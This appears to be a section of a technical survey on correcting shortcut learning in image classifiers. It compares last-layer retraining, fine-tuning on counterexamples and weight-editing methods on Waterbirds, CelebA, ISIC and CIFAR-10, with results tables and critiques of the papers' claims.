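Researchers sometimes have, or can collect, images in which the shortcut does not predict the label, such as landbirds over water. A network can learn from these images directly, without a mask or an editing program. Such images are usually scarce, so the methods in this section change as little of the trained network as possible.

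### Retraining the last layer

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer, which computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train the whole network as usual, then freeze the earlier layers and fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set in which every combination of class and shortcut is equally common. Building this set requires group labels, which give each image's class and whether it contains the shortcut.

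For Waterbirds, they drew the balanced set from the validation images, using all of the smallest group and the same number of images from each of the other groups. An L1 penalty, whose strength is the only setting to tune, allows the new layer to drop features. They fitted the layer on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

The table compares the result with Group DRO, which trains the network to reduce the loss on the group with the highest loss. Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. The mean accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data, so they are close to in-distribution accuracy.

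| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Retraining one layer worked about as well as Group DRO. Mean accuracy fell by about four points, as expected when a network stops using a helpful shortcut.

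The method works because the earlier layers have usually learned the core features already. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by training networks on several versions of Waterbirds and testing them on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
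| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, and it scored below chance on the worst group. When the background was removed, it classified birds almost as well as a network trained on grey backgrounds. The logits for a whole image were also close to the sum of the separate logits for the bird and the background. Reducing the weight of the background features therefore leaves most of the evidence about the bird intact.

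These networks started from ImageNet weights, which may already contain good features for birds. But the core feature was usually also recoverable from networks trained on smaller datasets without pretraining, even those that scored 0% on the worst group. The main exception was a dataset with a simple digit above a photograph of a car or truck, when the digit predicted the label perfectly. Apparently, a network can fail to learn a difficult core feature well if a much easier shortcut always predicts the label.

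Retraining the last layer on the original training images is less effective than retraining it on held-out images. One possible reason is that a network fits its training images so closely that the features of each class collapse towards a single point, which doesn't happen on new images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes the success of held-out retraining mainly to the better balance of groups in the held-out set. When that set has the same imbalance as the training data, the gain is limited.

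Retraining only the last layer also has limits. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues used images whose texture had been replaced with that of paintings, so that only shape predicted the label. Training a whole ResNet-50 on these images raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 81.4%, but retraining just the last layer raised it to 34.0%.

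### Shortcuts that remain in the features

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) objected in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that spurious correlations may still affect the features after the last layer is retrained. They applied last-layer retraining to ISIC, which had no malignant images with patches, so they pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for retraining and 479 for testing.

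| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The lowest of the four accuracies rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points. Le and colleagues found that the new layer gave zero weight to 96% of the individual features, including some that responded mainly to the patch. But some of the features it kept responded to the lesion only when there was no patch, and otherwise responded to the patch.

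The accuracies are hard to interpret as a test of the patch's influence. Before retraining, a pasted patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions. After retraining, accuracy on both classes was higher with a patch than without one. This may be because, in the retraining set, every patch on a malignant lesion was pasted and every patch on a benign one was real. The new layer could have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, in which case the balanced set contained a new shortcut.

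The mixed features are not conclusive evidence either, because a linear layer can sometimes cancel a shortcut. Suppose the lesion contributes *c* and the patch contributes *s* to one feature, which equals *c* + *s*, and another feature equals *s*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *c*. This fails if there is no suitable second feature, or if the patch suppresses the response to the lesion, as it seemed to do in the examples. Le and colleagues also caution that the activation maps they relied on may be inaccurate and that their findings on ISIC may not extend to other datasets.

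In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) directly measured how much influence the shortcut kept after last-layer retraining. Each image joined a digit, the shortcut, to a photograph that determined the label. They replaced one half of each image with the same half of another image and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph's share of the total change was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. It was 95.6% for a network trained on data in which the digit was uninformative, so last-layer retraining removed only about half of the digit's excess influence.

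They trace much of the problem to the step before the last layer, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. For example, suppose a feature is 1 in every cell that shows a waterbird or water, and 0 elsewhere. A waterbird on land that covers 10 of the 49 cells gives an average of 0.20, while a landbird in front of 20 cells of water gives 0.41. Averaging removes the distinction between bird and water that was present in the separate cells.

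Chew and Wang therefore replaced the average with an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each position in each image. They trained it together with the last layer on the same balanced set, and the photograph's share rose to 95.2%. Retraining the last convolutional layer as well as the linear one reached only 85.7%, although it adjusted more weights than the attention module has. When colour was the shortcut and covered the digit completely, attention was no better than ordinary last-layer retraining, because the colour and the digit always appeared at the same positions.

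The gain in accuracy was smaller than the change in influence. The next table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks, trained from random weights, on images that contradict the shortcut. Methods that did not need the separate balanced set received its images as extra training data.

| Training | Digit and photograph | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.5% | 67.4% | 73.0% |
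| Groups reweighted | 76.1% | 75.0% | 79.4% |
| Group DRO | 78.9% | 76.7% | 82.2% |
| Last layer retrained | 75.6% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Last layer and attention | 79.0% | 74.6% | 89.7% |

Last-layer retraining was clearly better than Group DRO on UrbanCars and somewhat worse on the other two datasets. Both methods had the same images, but Group DRO also used group labels for the training set.

### Fifty counterexamples

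Fine-tuning on a few well-chosen images can also correct a network. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean images for 30 epochs, then continued training with a faint 4-by-4-pixel marker in the lower right corner of every automobile image.

To measure the shortcut's effect, they added the marker to 9,000 test images of other classes. This changed 33.5% of predictions for the network trained with markers, and 1.2% for the same network before it was trained on any.

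The main correction used 50 images. About half showed other classes with the marker and kept their true labels, and the rest showed automobiles without it. One control used the same images and labels without the markers. Another used 50 images chosen at random in proportion to class size. The table shows how much the share of changed predictions fell with 50 images and with two other set sizes.

| Images | Counterexamples | Same images, no markers | Random images |
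|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

With 50 counterexamples, the share fell from 0.335 to about 0.10. Further training on the same images without markers produced more than a third of that reduction. The markers account for the remaining 0.146 (95% confidence interval 0.120 to 0.177), and their effect was in the same direction in all five networks.

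Each correction used more data than the 50 images. It ran for five epochs, each of which also included 5,000 ordinary images to preserve what the network had already learned. A small additional penalty discouraged changes in the network's outputs. All three conditions used the same procedure, so the comparison between them is fair, but a researcher with only 50 images could not reproduce the procedure.

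Accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same updates to the network from before the markers were added, no run lost more than one percentage point of overall accuracy. The correction was incomplete, since the share of 0.10 was still about eight times that of the clean network. The shortcut was also unusually simple, and the researchers had planted it themselves and could add it to any image.

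### Locating and editing a layer

Weight editing requires even fewer images, but each image with the shortcut must be paired with a copy without it. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Peiyu Yang and colleagues use the difference between the two images to decide which layer to change.

The weight-editing method applies integrated gradients to each layer's activations, using the image that contains the shortcut as the reference. A unit's attribution is the change in its activation from this image to the clean copy, multiplied by its average gradient along the path between them. The method combines these attributions with the direction in which an edit would change the layer's weights, and selects the layer with the largest result.

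The edit treats the selected layer as a table that turns an input *k* into an output *v* = *Wk*. Let *k*\* be the layer's input for the image with the shortcut and *v*\* its output for the clean copy. The edit looks for new weights

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

that turn *k*\* into *v*\*, where *C* summarises the inputs that the layer normally receives and Λ is the vector to be found. For any other input *k*, the output changes by Λ multiplied by the single number *k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*. This number is close to zero for inputs unrelated to *k*\*, so the layer continues to treat them as before. The method then measures the predictions again, selects a layer again and repeats. It stops when the two images give nearly the same prediction or when overall accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount.

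The paper claims that the attributions in every layer add up to the same change in prediction, which would make the layers comparable. This is not true in general, because activations rarely change linearly when the image does. If a unit computes *h* = *x*² and the output is *h*², moving *x* from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1, but the formula gives 0.67. The score is therefore a heuristic. Peiyu Yang and colleagues checked it by editing every candidate layer separately in 12 networks. The score correctly identified the best layer in four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNet-B4s.

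The weight edits were compared with fine-tuning on cleaned images. On CIFAR-10, the shortcut was a logo on half of the images in one class, and on ISIC it was the coloured patch. The gap in the table is accuracy on images of the affected class with the shortcut minus accuracy on those without it, in percentage points. A network that ignores the shortcut should have a gap near zero.

| Correction | Cleaned images | CIFAR-10, gap | CIFAR-10, overall | ISIC, gap | ISIC, overall |
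|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.6 | 94.0% | 26.0 | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 11.4 | 93.3% | 21.0 | 79.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 10.7 | 93.5% | 11.5 | 80.5% |
| Edits | 1 | 1.9 | 92.9% | – | – |
| Edits | 10 | – | – | 1.5 | 80.0% |
| Edits | 20 | 0.1 | 94.0% | – | – |

With ten cleaned images on ISIC, the edits almost closed the gap, while fine-tuning reduced it by only five points. Neither method lowered overall accuracy. Fine-tuning with 20 images reduced the gap further, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 61.5% to 53.0%, compared with 61.0% after the edits. With a single pair on CIFAR-10, the edits lowered overall accuracy by about one point.

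Fine-tuning was at a disadvantage because it could change only the last convolutional layer. This does not explain the whole difference, since editing only a fixed final layer also reduced the gap on ISIC to 4.5 points. A more likely reason is that an edit specifies the exact activations the layer should produce, whereas ordinary fine-tuning supplies only a label. A fairer comparison would use fine-tuning with a loss such as ActDiff, which also compares the activations of an image and its edited copy.

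On ISIC, the accuracy gap between benign lesions with and without a patch closed because accuracy on those with a patch fell from 87.5% to 62.5%, the same as on those without one. The network lost the advantage the patch gave it but did not become better at recognising lesions. The test did not include malignant lesions with a patch.

On Waterbirds, where the shortcut is a whole background, the effect was smaller. Editing with ten cleaned images raised a ResNet-34's worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 69.2%, while fine-tuning on them raised it to 63.1%. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.7% with editing and fell to 86.5% with fine-tuning. Group DRO gained less than one point in the same test, far less than usual, so the baselines may have been poorly tuned.

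### Editing a single weight

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) changes only one weight per class in the last layer. The method copies the network and retrains the copy's last layer to recognise the shortcut, for example to distinguish water from land. It uses a score based on activations and gradients to find the connection that matters most for this task, then alters the same connection in the original network.

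If *w* is the weight of that connection and **w** the list of all the weights for the class, a full edit replaces *w* with

−(‖**w**‖² − *w*² + 1)/*w*.

For the weights 2, 1 and 1, the formula changes the 2 to −1.5. This reverses the weight's effect, although Hakemi and colleagues describe the formula as nullifying it. In practice, they move the weight 13% of the way to the new value for Waterbirds and 65% for CelebA.

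Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. The paper lists last-layer retraining at 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues published the same figures earlier, so these do not appear to come from a new side-by-side test.

The method also needs more information than a one-weight edit suggests. Retraining the copy used 16,788 images for Waterbirds and 202,599 for CelebA, with labels for the shortcut. Choosing the size of the edit requires some images with group labels, because Hakemi and colleagues choose it by checking each group's accuracy, although they say that the method needs no group annotations.

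### Requirements and missing comparisons

The table compares these methods with those from earlier sections. The last column lists comparisons in which the methods had the same images or masks.

| Method | What someone must supply | What changes in the network | Test under an equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance loss on pixels | Masks for some training images | All layers that are not frozen | Against image edits with the same masks |
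| Direction penalty | A shortcut label per image, with and without the shortcut in one class | Layers after the chosen one | Against last-layer retraining (Delzer and Bender) |
| Training on masked images | Masks and a way to fill the gaps | All layers that are not frozen | Against guidance losses, including on chest X-rays |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set with group labels | The last linear layer | Against Group DRO and the direction penalty |
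| Fine-tuning on counterexamples | Images that contradict the shortcut, plus ordinary ones | The layers being fine-tuned | Only against the same images without the marker |
| Attribution-guided editing | Pairs with and without the shortcut, plus images for checking accuracy | One selected layer at a time | Against fine-tuning the last convolutional layer |
| Single-weight editing | Images labelled for the shortcut, plus some with group labels | One weight per class | None |

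Delzer and Bender ran the closest test of a guidance loss against last-layer retraining. They gave both methods the same scarce images and started from the same faulty networks. Methods based on explanations, including the direction penalty, generally did better than last-layer retraining and Group DRO. The setting was hard for last-layer retraining because there were only eight exceptions per class, so a balanced subset of the training data could contain at most 32 images. The test also provides little evidence about masks, since the direction penalty doesn't use any.

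No published study appears to compare a pixel guidance loss with last-layer retraining under the same annotation budget, or either kind of weight editing with a guidance loss. Waterbirds results from different papers cannot replace these comparisons. The networks guided with 48 boxes were trained on Waterbirds-100, which has no exceptions, while Kirichenko and colleagues had both exceptions in the training set and a balanced validation set. The other studies also differed in architecture and pretraining.

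A fair test would have to count the images used to choose hyperparameters. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labelled images should use them to improve the network, not just tune it. This applies to guidance losses whose λ was chosen on validation images that contradict the shortcut, because those images could have been used to retrain the last layer.

The two approaches may also work together. Chew and Wang found that last-layer retraining improved when they first trained the network with a loss meant to diversify its features. A guidance loss might similarly improve the features before the last layer is retrained. Kirichenko and colleagues also suggest using masks to guide which features the last layer uses.
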